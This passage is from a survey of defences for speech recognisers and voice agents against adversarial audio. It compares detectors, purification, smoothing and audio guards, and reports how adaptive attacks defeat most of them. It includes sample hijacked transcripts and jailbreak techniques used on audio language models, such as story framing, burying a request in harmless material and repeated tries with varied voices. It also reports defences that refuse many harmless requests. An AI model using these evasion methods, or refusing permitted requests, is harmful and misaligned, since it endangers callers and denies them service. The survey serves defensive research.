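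In one example, the speaker said "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about", but the perturbation made the recogniser output "browse to evil dot com". After WaveGuard rounded each sample to one of 64 levels, the recogniser output the speaker's sentence with only two letters missing. The transcripts from before and after rounding had almost nothing in common, so the detector could flag the clip. Rounding the unperturbed recording left its transcript unchanged.

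The second pass takes much longer than most of the distortions. On an ordinary processor, DeepSpeech needed 2.5 seconds per clip, and the clips averaged about four seconds. Two passes in sequence would take longer than the clip, so the system would fall steadily further behind. Running both at once avoids this, and the only added delay is the distortion, which took 1 millisecond for rounding and 148 milliseconds for resampling (converting the audio to a lower sampling rate and back). A recogniser with a real-time factor of 0.1 could run both passes on one machine.

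Rounding can be applied to audio as it arrives, but WaveGuard's filter sets its limits from the median frequency of the whole clip. A live version would have to estimate those limits from the audio received so far.

When attackers did not know about WaveGuard, the five distortions classified 98.5% to 100% of clips correctly against Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 83% to 92% against a universal perturbation, the kind best suited to live speech. Such a perturbation garbles the speaker's words instead of replacing them with a different phrase, so the two transcripts are more alike. The test had only 100 harmless clips, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of about 3%.

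Hussain and colleagues then attacked their own detector with full knowledge of it. When it used rounding, resampling or filtering, its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and the perturbations stayed quiet. It did better with two distortions that reduce the speech to either its energy in 80 frequency bands or a model of the vocal tract, then rebuild the sound from that. To beat these, the attacker needed a perturbation with a peak about a sixth as high as the speech's, more than 25 times the peak needed against an undefended recogniser. They were also the slowest distortions, at 0.57 and 0.78 seconds per clip, far over a voice agent's 100-millisecond limit.

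These results are dated because they come from DeepSpeech and another recogniser of that period. On hijacked audio language models, WaveGuard did little better than guessing.

### Compare the recogniser with itself

Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, run the recogniser three times on the unmodified audio, storing numbers in a different format each time, one with 32 bits and two with 16. The tiny rounding differences rarely change the transcript of ordinary speech but often break an adversarial perturbation. The check took 0.08 seconds per recording on a data-centre processor with a fairly small recogniser. An older method, which keeps adding random noise until the transcript changes, took 7.36 seconds.

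On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the precision check scored above 0.9 on two kinds of recogniser but only 0.77 to 0.86 on Whisper. An attack optimised for all three formats at once succeeded on every attempt and lowered the score to about 0.48.

They also tested a defence that needs no extra pass and picks one of the formats at random for each input. Whisper still transcribed the attacker's exact phrase in 49% to 73% of trials with Carlini and Wagner's attack, partly because the defence sometimes picks the format the attacker prepared the sound for.

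Another check that takes little compute measures how uncertain the recogniser is about each piece of text it outputs. Like the transcript detector for maritime radio, it needs no extra pass, but it needs the recogniser's internal probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide. In the same 2026 test, it scored 0.94 to 0.99 on Whisper. An adaptive attack on other recognisers, tested on German speech, cut its score to about 0.7.

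Combining the two checks did not stop the adaptive attack either. One combination scored no better than guessing, but the attacker needed far more noise to beat it, in one case with slightly more energy than the speech itself. An attacker might need less noise with more rounds of optimisation, because the researchers gave the adaptive attack 1,000 rounds and the ordinary attack 4,000. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a 2020 re-evaluation of published defences, mostly for images, had already concluded that combinations of weak defences still appear weak.

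### Check that the transcript stays consistent over time

A speech recogniser's transcript of the first half of a recording should roughly match the first half of its transcript of the whole recording. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses this to detect adversarial audio with one extra, shorter pass. An adversarial perturbation works as a unit, so cutting the recording disrupts it and the transcripts no longer match. For an ordinary recording, the recogniser transcribed the whole as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and the first half as "then good bye said the raps". For a perturbed one, it transcribed the whole as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment" and the first half as "he goes cancer".

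This comparison forces a wait, because the recogniser needs the later sound in order to reinterpret the earlier part. If the part is a share k of the whole, then

extra wait = length of the part × (1/k − 1)

With k at one half, a verdict on the first two seconds needs another two seconds of sound. With k at four fifths, the wait drops to half a second, and the detector's score in Yang's tests rose slightly, from about 0.93 to as much as 0.97. A half-second wait would suit a readback check but not a voice agent that has to answer as soon as the caller stops.

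A streaming recogniser cannot avoid the wait by checking its own running transcript. It bases each word on past sound and a short look-ahead, so its text for the first half would nearly always match with or without the second half, whether or not there was an attack. The check works only with a recogniser that uses sound from well after the moment it is transcribing, as DeepSpeech did.

The method still works against attackers who do not know about it. Pizarro and colleagues measured scores of 0.91 to 0.96 on Whisper in 2026. However, it failed completely on recordings of one or two words, which is often the length of an urgent command, and they had to leave those recordings out of the test.

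Yang and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks. An attacker who knew where the detector would cut the recording lowered the detector's score to about 0.6. When the detector chose the cut at random, the score stayed near 0.89, so they concluded that this version was robust. In their 2020 re-evaluation, Hussain and colleagues attacked the random version by preparing the sound for several possible cuts at once. They reported that this fooled the detector every time with little added noise.

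### Ask a second recogniser

*A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes running several different recognisers in parallel and flagging any sound on which they disagree. Each recogniser adds a full pass of computation but doesn't have to wait for later audio, and the slowest one sets the delay.

The method assumes that a sound crafted for one recogniser will not produce the same words in another. Eisenhofer and colleagues object that the same assumption had already failed for images. Some targeted attacks on speech recognisers have transferred to other recognisers, but most of the transfer described so far only causes errors. If the two recognisers make different errors, they will still disagree and the check will raise an alarm.

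Ordinary disagreement between recognisers is a bigger problem for radio. If two recognisers each get 10% of a pilot's words wrong, they may disagree on up to 20% of words without any attack. A wrong digit in an altitude may change only one word in seven, so a threshold loose enough to allow for ordinary errors would miss it. Software could compare only the values that matter, such as the altitude, and prompt the controller to ask for a repeat when they differ.

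An adaptive attacker has to find one sound that fools every recogniser, which the 2018 paper argues is difficult. Pizarro's adaptive attack did fool one model in three number formats at once, but separate recognisers differ much more than those three versions do, so whether one sound can fool them all remains an open question.

### Add noise, compress or resample

Some defences alter every input and transcribe only the altered version, so they need no extra transcription pass and little or no audio from later in the recording. Yang and colleagues tested simple ones in 2018. Rounding the samples cut the success rate of an attack on one-word commands from 84% to 2.1%. Against sentences, an adaptive attack beat rounding, resampling and smoothing in 90% to 100% of cases, but it needed a louder perturbation. On audiobook recordings, the perturbation's peak rose from 36 dB below the speech's peak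 to 11 dB below for rounding, and to between 21 and 26 dB below for the others.

Adding random noise to the input can mask an adversarial perturbation, but it also masks speech. When Olivier and Raj added noise to the input of a small Whisper model under attack at 35 dB, the word error rate fell from 90% to 36%, but the error rate on clean speech rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. More noise raised the clean-speech error rate to 19% without giving any further protection against the attack.

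Sadasivan and colleagues found in 2025 that defences against their attack on audio language models varied widely in effectiveness. The attack still succeeded every time when they changed the sampling rate by 20%. Standard noise reduction cut the success rate to 70% when they fed the sound in digitally and to zero when they had played and re-recorded it. EnCodec stopped nearly all the attacks. It is a neural codec, which compresses sound into entries from fixed lists and rebuilds it from them, and this tends to erase small changes. The group warned that an attacker who knew about these defences could design around them.

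In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested that warning on speech recognisers. The table shows word error rates in percent when the attacker ignores the codec.

| Processing before the recogniser | Whisper (base) | Wav2Vec 2.0 (base) |
|---|---|---|
| None, clean speech | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| None, under attack | 38.5 | 10.1 |
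| MP3 | 19.6 | 17.5 |
| Opus | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| EnCodec | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| Mimi (neural codec) | 8.9 | 5.2 |

Wav2Vec 2.0 performed worse with the conventional codecs MP3 and Opus than with no defence, because heavy compression also damages the speech. The neural codecs look excellent, but their advantage depended on the attacker. Attack software searches for a perturbation by calculating which small change would help most, and a codec that rounds each value to the nearest entry in a fixed table hides this information. The codecs looked robust under a common adaptive test that ignores the rounding. When Prescott and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the rounding instead, the benefit of choosing a medium level of compression largely disappeared. They do not claim that theirs is the strongest possible attack.

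### Remove what people cannot hear

Dompteur, a 2021 system from Eisenhofer's group, removes inaudible sound frame by frame and takes almost no computing time. It discards everything below the hearing threshold, as well as frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. The recogniser has to be trained on the filtered speech.

When the researchers gave filtered speech to an ordinary recogniser, its word error rate rose from 5.9% to 8.7%, so it had been relying partly on sound that people cannot hear. Retraining reduced the error rate to 6.1%.

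An attacker with full knowledge still succeeded on all 50 test recordings at this setting, though with louder noise. Raising the deletion threshold by 12 dB cut the number of successful attacks to 2 of 50 and increased the error rate on clean speech to 7.4%. At 14 dB, no attack succeeded, and the error rate was 7.8%.

These are the strongest results against an adaptive attacker among the older defences, but they cover only attacks that aim for a particular phrase. Eisenhofer and colleagues excluded attacks that aim only to cause an error because these are fairly easy, but causing errors may be all that someone jamming ship radio wants. Retraining is also a larger obstacle now, because their recogniser was trained on 81 hours of speech and Whisper's English models on 438,000.

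### Block ultrasound at the microphone

The microphone circuitry that turns an ultrasonic command into speech does not respond in exact proportion to the sound s, but roughly as

output ≈ a·s + b·s²

where b is small. Squaring an ultrasonic signal produces a copy of the command at speech frequencies. Aravindhan and colleagues cite the Dolphin Attack, which used this effect on the assistants Siri and Google Now.

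A filter that weakens ultrasound before it reaches the part that does the squaring is cheap and adds practically no delay. The copy that the squaring produces depends on the square of the ultrasound's amplitude, so weakening the ultrasound by 20 dB weakens the copy by 40 dB. To compensate, an attacker who knows about the filter would have to play the sound at ten times the amplitude, which takes a hundred times the power.

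The filter that blocks ultrasound has to be in the hardware. Audio recorded at 16,000 samples a second contains nothing above 8,000 Hz, so software receives only the audible copy of the command. Software can look for side effects of the squaring that produced the copy, or for a second voice, but this is less reliable. The voice-separating defence that Liu's group built let 34% of ultrasonic commands through.

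Ship and car makers can choose their microphones, but a company running a telephone agent cannot, because the conversion happens in the caller's handset. The filter also does nothing against audible attacks or laser light aimed at the microphone.

A similar fix is available for multilingual recognisers. Whisper detects the language of a recording unless the operator specifies it. Olivier and Raj made it misidentify the language with a single universal perturbation about 40 dB below the speech, which raised word error rates by 20 to 40 percentage points. On a channel where everyone speaks English, setting the language in advance removes the detection step and adds no processing time.

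### Train on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked recordings to a recogniser's training data so that the recogniser learns to transcribe them correctly. It adds no delay in use because the extra work happens during training.

That work can take a lot of computing time. Olivier and Raj needed about two minutes on one data-centre processor to attack a typical utterance with 200 steps on a mid-sized Whisper model. At 10 steps, each clip would take about 6 seconds. Attacking all 438,000 hours of Whisper's English training data once, in ten-second clips, would then take about 30 processor-years. A large company could do this in 11 days on 1,000 processors, but an air traffic control supplier would probably have to retrain on a small part of the data.

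Training on far more ordinary speech did little to protect Whisper from attack. Olivier and Raj compared a Whisper model with a recogniser of similar size trained on about 1,000 hours of audiobooks. Whisper had learned from several hundred times as much speech and coped far better with random noise, but under attack at 40 dB its word error rate was 62%, compared with 63% for the other model.

Accuracy on clean speech can also suffer, as it did when Chiquier's group retrained DeepSpeech, and their adapted attack still worked.

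The most lasting weakness of adversarial training is its coverage. Prescott and colleagues note that it typically helps only against the kinds of perturbation in the training data. Liao and colleagues designed their attack with this in mind. The attack rebuilds the utterance, and a recogniser trained on added noise has not learned to resist that.

### Delay and survival

The table counts only passes beyond the one the system already needs. The delays are from the tests described above, and faster hardware would shorten the computing time.

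| Defence | Extra passes | Added delay | Needs later sound | Against an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, resample or filter, then compare | 1 | 1–148 ms if passes run in parallel | Little or none, except for WaveGuard's filter | Fails |
| Rebuild speech, then compare | 1 | 0.6–0.8 s if passes run in parallel | Little | Fails, but only to much louder noise |
| Compare number formats | 2 | About 80 ms | No | Fails |
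| Measure output uncertainty | 0 | Almost none | No | Mostly fails |
| Consistency over time | 1, shorter | A quarter to all of the length of the part checked | Yes | Fails |
| Several recognisers | 1 for each | That of the slowest recogniser | No | Unsettled |
| Add noise | 0 | Almost none | No | At best partial, and clean speech suffers |
| Neural codec | 0 | Short | Little | Much of the benefit disappears |
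| Remove inaudible sound | 0 | Almost none | Little | Targeted attacks become audible or fail |
| Ultrasound filter | 0 | Almost none | No | Should hold, but only against ultrasound |
| Adversarial training | 0 | None | No | Partial, mainly for attacks like those in training |

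## Can purification and certified smoothing run in real time?

Purification can now process speech faster than it arrives, but the fastest version designed to counter attacks has been tested only on complete recordings. Smoothing, the only defence here with a mathematical guarantee, needs thousands of passes through the model for each decision, which is too slow for a live speech recogniser. Both start by adding random noise, which on its own does little against an attacker who expects it. Purification then removes the noise, while smoothing takes a vote over the model's outputs for many noisy copies.

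### Drown the perturbation, then clean up

Purification usually relies on a diffusion model, a neural network that has learned to remove noise from recordings. The purifier first adds noise of its own:

noisy sound = √a × received sound + √(1 − a) × random noise

The number a starts at 1 and falls slightly with each noise step, so more steps leave less of the received sound and more noise. The network then runs once per step, each time estimating the remaining noise and subtracting part of it. A perturbation depends on fine detail, so adding noise several times stronger than the perturbation usually destroys it. The network rebuilds something close to the ordinary speech it learned from.

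*Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method from images to sound in a system called AudioPure. It used three steps, after which a is about 0.9994 and the added noise has a typical size of about 0.024, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. The attacker could change each sample by at most 0.002, about a twelfth of the typical noise.

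The test used one-second recordings of spoken digits, and the attackers knew the whole defence. AudioPure classified 84% of the attacked clips correctly. Adversarial training got 71% right when the attacker could change each audio sample only by a limited amount, and 65% when the limit was on the total energy of the change. Accuracy with simple filters or smoothing was 1% or less. AudioPure lowered accuracy on clean clips from 100% to 97%. Adversarial training did better against an attacker who could only query the model, classifying 92% correctly compared with AudioPure's 86%.

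The defender has to choose the number of steps without knowing how strong the attack will be. When Wu's group allowed perturbations eight times larger, accuracy was 53% with three steps and 69% with five. Against the original perturbations, going from three steps to ten lowered accuracy from 89% to 67%, because the extra noise erased the speech too.

Wu's group also proved that each noise step shrinks the Kullback-Leibler divergence between attacked and clean audio, which sets the shortest possible detection delay. The smaller divergence helps the model that interprets the sound but leaves less evidence for a detector. A system that uses both purification and a detector should therefore run the detector before purification.

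AudioPure's main limitation, according to its paper, is the extra time and computing it needs. On an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, processing a clip of about one second took 1.02 seconds with three purification steps, compared with 0.10 seconds without purification, so the system could barely keep up with live audio.

### From digits to sentences

Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested the same purifier on 900 English sentences lasting one to seven seconds. They attacked DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's method, which produced the attacker's exact phrase in 71% to 94% of cases, depending on sentence length. Purification with two noise steps cut that to zero. But the attack targeted only the recogniser, so the result does not show how often an attack that accounted for the purifier would succeed.

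Purification also failed to recover the speaker's own words. For the longest sentences, two steps raised the share of correct characters under attack only from 25% to 40%, and lowered it on clean speech from 86% to 65%. An attacker who only wanted to garble a radio message would still have succeeded. Part of the damage may come from the denoiser, a ready-made version of the DiffWave network that its developers had trained on spoken digits.

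Kühne's group also built a detector that works like WaveGuard, using purification as the distortion. It caught 94% to 98% of attacks but flagged 19% to 24% of harmless sentences. On a modest graphics card, it took 8.4 seconds to process sentences of six to seven seconds, so it would fall behind a continuous speaker.

DiffWave also has a delay that faster hardware cannot remove, because it processes each moment using the sound before and after it. The layer sizes that Kühne's group lists imply that a single pass can draw on 12,285 later samples, or 0.77 seconds, and repeated passes reach further. Distant samples probably matter less, so a shorter look-ahead might work, with some loss of quality. The voice agent in the earlier example already waits 300 milliseconds for silence, which would cover less than half of a single pass's look-ahead.

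### Is the slow half necessary?

The main challenge to the view that purification is too slow came in July 2026, in Bai, Chen and colleagues' *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*. They tested AudioPure with its second half removed and measured the equal error rate on speaker verification.

An attack raised the equal error rate from 1.25% to 69.35%, and AudioPure with one step reduced it to 3.85%. Adding the noise without removing it gave an error rate of 4.05%, with less than a tenth of the computing. Scaling the sound down by √a without adding noise gave no protection, so the noise seemed to provide most of the protection.

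Bai's group then replaced the denoiser with a network that runs once and predicts what noise to add to each recording, although part of the noise stays random. The network trained on clean and attacked versions of the same speech and learned to add noise that left the speaker recognisable to an unchanged verifier. This purifier has a real-time factor of 0.014 on an Nvidia L40S, a data-centre card with 48 GB of memory.

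The table shows equal error rates in percent for one kind of attack, run for 50 steps.

| Defence | No attack | Attacker unaware of the defence | Adaptive attack | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | – | – |
| Plain noise | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 | 0.006 |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 | 0.050 |
| Learned noise, one step | 1.75 | 4.45 | 11.15 | 0.014 |
| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 | 0.014 |

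Across three kinds of attack at several strengths, the one-step version averaged 3.0% to 3.6%, compared with about 60% without a defence.

Noise alone does not seem to be enough. In the adaptive column, plain noise failed once the attacker allowed for it, while AudioPure held up much better. One AudioPure step adds noise of the same strength as the plain noise in the table, so the difference must come from the denoising network. Some kind of network therefore seems necessary, but it may not need to be slow, since the learned predictor did about as well as AudioPure with just over a quarter of the computation.

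The reason the networks help is less clear. They may remove the perturbation, or they may only make it harder for attack software to calculate a good one, as happened with neural codecs. A simpler version of the learned predictor, which adds its noise without the diffusion formula, did worse than plain noise under adaptive attack, at 53%. The adaptive attack also ran for only 50 steps. Without a defence, increasing the steps from 50 to 200 raised the error rate from 69% to 81%, so a longer adaptive attack might also do more damage to the defended system.

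These results cover only speaker verification. Bai's group also ran Whisper on 1,000 purified audiobook recordings. Its word error rate was 3.1%, compared with 3.9% on the originals, so the purifier does little harm to ordinary transcripts. But none of the attacks tried to change a transcript. A verifier can average its evidence over a whole utterance, while a speech recogniser has to get each word right.

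The tests used whole utterances, not streamed audio or short windows. The factor of 0.014 shows that the computation can keep up with incoming audio, but not how well the predictor works on only half a second of speech. The predictor may also need audio from after the section it is processing, because Bai's group built it from a version of DiffWave.

### Denoisers that work on live speech

If adaptive attackers make a denoiser necessary, it has to run in real time, and some denoisers are still far too slow. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) used a large image model to purify images of the sound's frequencies before passing them to a synthetic-speech detector. Every recording gets a light purification, which took 6 to 9 seconds on an Nvidia RTX A6000. If that changes the detector's score a lot, the recording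 also gets a strong purification, which took another 24 to 45 seconds.

Adaptive attackers kept the change in score just below the threshold, which cut the share of attacks sent for strong purification from over 90% to about a third. On one of the two detectors tested this way, rounding the samples worked better, with an equal error rate under attack of 17%, compared with 25%. Rounding also takes almost no time, but the test had only 240 recordings, so the gap is uncertain.

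Engineers working on phone call quality have made denoisers much faster. Lay, Makarov and Gerkmann (2025), in *Diffusion Buffer*, keep the most recent frames of audio in a buffer and give the newest the most noise. Each pass cleans every frame in the buffer a little, and a frame leaves when it is clean. Their system had a delay of 0.3 to 1 second on a graphics card. A follow-up, *Diffusion Buffer for Online Generative Speech Enhancement* (2025), explains that the network runs only once for each new piece of sound, but the frames have to wait in the buffer.

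Other designs avoid most of the wait. *Towards Real-Time Generative Speech Restoration with Flow-Matching* (Hsieh and Braun, 2025) describes a related method that needs only five passes and no future audio, and has a total delay of 20 milliseconds. *Real-time Speech Restoration using Data Prediction Mean Flows* (Braun, 2026) reports sound quality similar to that of the best existing system with 120 times less computation.

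For methods like these, the remaining delay comes from cutting sound into frames. *Real-Time Streamable Generative Speech Restoration with Flow Matching* (2025) gives the formula:

total delay = (frame length − 1 + step between frames) / samples per second

With the usual 400-sample frames, a step of 160 samples and 16,000 samples a second, the delay is 35 milliseconds. This would fit into the voice agent's spare 100 milliseconds, provided the computing for each frame finishes before the next frame arrives.

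The developers designed these systems to remove background noise, echo and compression damage, and did not test them as defences. A fast denoiser might remove an adversarial perturbation, or the attacker might be able to fool it too. To find out, researchers would have to attack it with full knowledge of how it works.

### A vote with a guarantee

Every result so far depends on the attacks that researchers tried. Randomised smoothing can rule out a class of attacks, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The system makes many copies of the sound, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and gives the most common answer. A small perturbation moves all the noisy copies slightly in the same direction. They still overlap almost completely with the copies the clean sound would have produced, so the share of copies that give each answer can change only a little.

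The guarantee has an exact size. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, give the standard formula:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the typical size of the added noise, and p is the share of noisy copies that produce the winning answer, which must be more than half. Φ⁻¹(p) converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 84% gives about 1 and 97.7% gives about 2. No perturbation smaller than R can change the answer. A perturbation's size is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to every audio sample, so the guarantee depends on the perturbation's total energy.

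Smoothing is slow because the system can only estimate p from the votes it collects. Park's group required 99.9% confidence in each guarantee. At that level, even a unanimous vote of nine copies gives no guarantee. The table shows the largest possible radius when every copy agrees, and the time needed if passes take 20 milliseconds each and run in sequence.

| Noisy copies | Largest provable radius | Time in sequence |
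|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.38 × σ | 0.32 s |
| 100 | 1.50 × σ | 2 s |
| 1,000 | 2.46 × σ | 20 s |
| 10,000 | 3.20 × σ | 3 min 20 s |
| 100,000 | 3.81 × σ | 33 min 20 s |

Running 1,000 passes at once would avoid the 20-second wait but take 1,000 times the computing power of a single pass. A processor that runs a recogniser at a real-time factor of 0.1 can keep up with ten copies, so a single radio channel would need 100 processors. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time these passes take as the method's main weakness. A small sound classifier is a better candidate for smoothing, since one graphics card can run many copies of it at once.

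### How little the radius covers

Park's group used 10,000 noisy copies of each one-second spoken command. With σ at 0.02, the median radius was 0.064, the largest that can be certified with 10,000 copies. The vote was therefore unanimous for at least half the commands, and for those only the number of copies limited the guarantee.

That radius corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 66 dB, so the perturbation has about a four-millionth of the speech's energy. Most of the attacks described so far are much louder, at 15 to 40 dB, so the guarantee is correct but does not cover them.

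Longer recordings make this worse because the radius limits the perturbation's total energy across all samples. A perturbation spread evenly over ten seconds instead of one divides the same energy among ten times as many samples, so its average size per sample must be √10 (about 3.2) times smaller. Park's measurements show the same effect. The median radius for five-second environmental sounds was also 0.064, but there it corresponded to 73 dB. The extra 7 dB comes from the recordings being five times as long.

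More noise would give a larger certified radius but would soon mask the speech. For one second of sound, a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies covers only perturbations at least about 32 dB quieter than the smoothing noise. A guarantee against a perturbation 30 dB below the speech would therefore need noise 2 dB louder than the speech. For ten seconds of sound, the noise would have to be 12 dB louder than the speech.

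Wu's group combined smoothing with a denoiser, using 100,000 noisy copies of each clip. They guaranteed the right answer for 40% of the spoken digits against perturbations averaging 0.002 per sample. When they attacked AudioPure with perturbations of the same energy, it still got 84% right. The guarantee has to hold against every possible perturbation of that size, and it required much heavier noise. With that noise, they could certify only 45% of clips even at a radius of zero, meaning no perturbation at all.

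### What a limit on energy leaves out

The guarantee covers only small changes added to the sound, and many ordinary changes are too large. An echo with a tenth of the speech's amplitude (20 dB below the speech) has about 40,000 times the energy that Park's median guarantee allows. Turning the volume up by 0.05% would reach that limit unless the system evened out the volume first. An attack disguised as room echo, or a second voice giving commands, falls well outside the guarantee. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

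The guarantee also depends on where the system adds the noise. If it adds noise to the spectral features instead of the waveform, the guarantee covers changes to the features, but it does not convert directly into a limit on changes to the sound itself. On environmental sounds, Park's group could certify 68% of clips with noise on the features and 66% with noise on the waveform, but the two figures describe different kinds of protection. Processing after the noise also affects the guarantee. When the group clipped samples that had become too loud, the share of spoken commands it could certify fell from 92% to 80%, and the guarantee applied to the classifier with clipping, not to the original one.

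### Voting on whole sentences

Voting across noisy copies of an input works when there are only a few possible answers, but a speech recogniser can output any sentence. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so no sentence won. Instead, they aligned the transcripts by the timing of their words and picked the most common word at each position. They also briefly retrained the recogniser on noisy speech.

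Sixteen copies gave most of the benefit. A processor can usually run 16 copies together, so this adds little delay, though it still takes 16 times the computation. Using more than 50 copies was impractical because the time for the vote grew faster than the number of copies.

The attackers knew the defence and averaged their calculations over 16 noisy passes. They could still force a transcript close to their chosen phrase, but only with a much louder perturbation. The signal-to-noise ratio they needed fell from 27 dB without the defence to 14 dB with moderate smoothing noise and 8 dB with more. The word error rate on clean speech rose from 8% to 11% with moderate noise and 14% with more. Attacks meant only to cause errors ruined every transcript from the undefended recogniser at 25 dB, but did the same to the defended one only at 10 to 15 dB. The test covered 100 recordings and used an old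 successor to DeepSpeech.

This practical defence carries no useful guarantee, since 16 copies can prove a radius of at most 0.38σ. Olivier and Raj proved a version of the formula for transcripts. If the noisy recogniser's word error rate is below some limit with probability p, it will still be below that limit more than half the time under any perturbation smaller than R. Applying this to a large recogniser takes thousands of passes, which they considered an open problem. Even if that much computing were feasible, a limit of 15% would allow one wrong digit in a seven-word instruction.

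## Can a guard protect a voice agent without slowing it down?

A guard can usually run fast enough for a voice agent, but the guards that add no noticeable delay stop only some attacks. A guard is a separate, usually smaller model that judges whether an input or output is harmful. Unlike purification, which alters every recording, a guard leaves the audio unchanged and affects harmless callers only when it raises a false alarm. The best detection results so far come from signals that appear only after the caller has finished speaking or the agent has begun to answer.

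### Transcribing first

The common approach is to transcribe the caller's words and run a text classifier on the transcript. Ranjan and colleagues estimate that this takes 250 to 320 milliseconds, with 180 to 220 for a small version of Whisper to produce the transcript and another 50 to 100 for the classifier. That is about three times the 100 milliseconds left over in the earlier voice agent example.

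For many agents this overstates the delay. A cascade already transcribes the speech, so the filter adds only its own 50 to 100 milliseconds. An audio language model produces no transcript, so the guard has to run its own speech recogniser. Even then, the guard can run while the model prepares its answer, so the full delay occurs only when the agent has to wait for the verdict before the model starts.

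### A verdict from the sound itself

VoiceSHIELD-Small, which Ranjan's group released in March 2026, classifies speech directly from the audio, without waiting for a transcript. The group works for Emvo, a voice AI company, so the accuracy figures come from the vendor. The guard reuses the encoder of a small Whisper model, which turns a 30-second window of sound into 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. It averages them into a single vector, and a small network converts that average into a probability that the speech is malicious. Only this network, which has about 130,000 of the model's 88 million parameters, was trained on examples of attacks.

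Once the clip is complete, the guard takes 45 to 60 milliseconds to return a verdict on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a fast graphics card. It takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range RTX A4000 and 250 to 300 on an Apple M2 Pro processor. The guard therefore fits into the example's spare 100 milliseconds on the RTX 4090, barely fits on the A4000, and doesn't fit on the M2 Pro.

In the vendor's test, the guard caught 97.7% of attacks, but the test clips came from the same collection as the training clips. In both sets, voice actors read English sentences, and security researchers had written the malicious ones, so the test phrases were much like those the guard was trained on. The guard's developers advise against using it for urgent medical decisions or anywhere a missed attack could do permanent damage, which would rule out a cockpit or an emergency line.

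### Why averaging suits streaming badly

The averaging step gives every vector the same weight:

average = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) / T

Here e₁ is the vector for the first 20 milliseconds and T is the number of vectors. Ranjan's group chose averaging partly because it reduces the influence of brief sounds, and they expected malicious intent to usually show in a sustained pattern. That is reasonable for a recording of a single request.

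In a live call, a caller might chat harmlessly for 20 seconds and then give a two-second malicious instruction. Those two seconds supply 100 of the 1,100 vectors in the average, or 9%. If the caller had opened with the instruction, it would have supplied all of the vectors at the moment it ended. The verdict therefore depends on how long the caller has been talking, which an attacker can choose. The effect may be smaller in practice, because Whisper's attention mechanism lets each vector include information from the rest of the window.

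Page's running score avoids this weakness because it never falls below zero. A streaming guard could score short overlapping windows and add up the evidence in the same way. But it would have to learn to classify short windows, and very short phrases were among the few attacks that VoiceSHIELD missed.

Whisper's encoder also has to process each window from scratch. Producing a new verdict every half second would take up 9% to 12% of the RTX 4090's time, 18% to 24% of the A4000's and at least half of the Apple processor's. That load is manageable for one call but heavy for a call centre handling many at once.

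### An independent test

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the guard VoiceSHIELD on ten open audio language models against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give harmful answers it should refuse. The attacker here is the caller. A synthetic voice spoke 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from the text collection JailbreakBench. The study compared the guard with a defensive prompt, a written instruction telling the model to watch for harmful requests.

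The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the ten models. In the rows with 20 tries, an attack counts as successful if at least one try worked.

| Attack | No defence | Guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, spoken plainly | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Jailbreak wording, spoken aloud | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Request framed as a story | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request placed among harmless material | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
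| 20 tries with varied voices | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| 20 tries with altered sound | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Average | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

The guard stopped nearly all attacks that used spoken jailbreak wording, the kind it was trained on. It did almost nothing when the harmful request was surrounded by harmless material. This is expected of a guard that averages, although the disguise may also have made the words themselves look safer.

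The success rate of repeated tries with varied voices barely fell, from 45.8% to 44.1%. The tries varied the speaker's accent, emotion, age, gender, speed and language, while VoiceSHIELD had been trained only on English. If each try had the same independent chance of success, 45.8% over 20 tries would mean about 3% per try, so an attacker who can keep calling back does not need a high chance on any one call.

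The guard also increased refusals of harmless requests by 13.6 percentage points, about 90 times the vendor's false alarm rate of 0.15%. This comparison puts the guard at a disadvantage because JailbreakBench's harmless requests deliberately resemble the harmful ones in theme, while the vendor's harmless clips were requests such as setting a timer. VoiceSHIELD also learned to detect attempts to manipulate a voice agent, which only partly overlap with dangerous questions. Even so, a bank's callers will sometimes make requests that are more like JailbreakBench's harmless ones than the vendor's.

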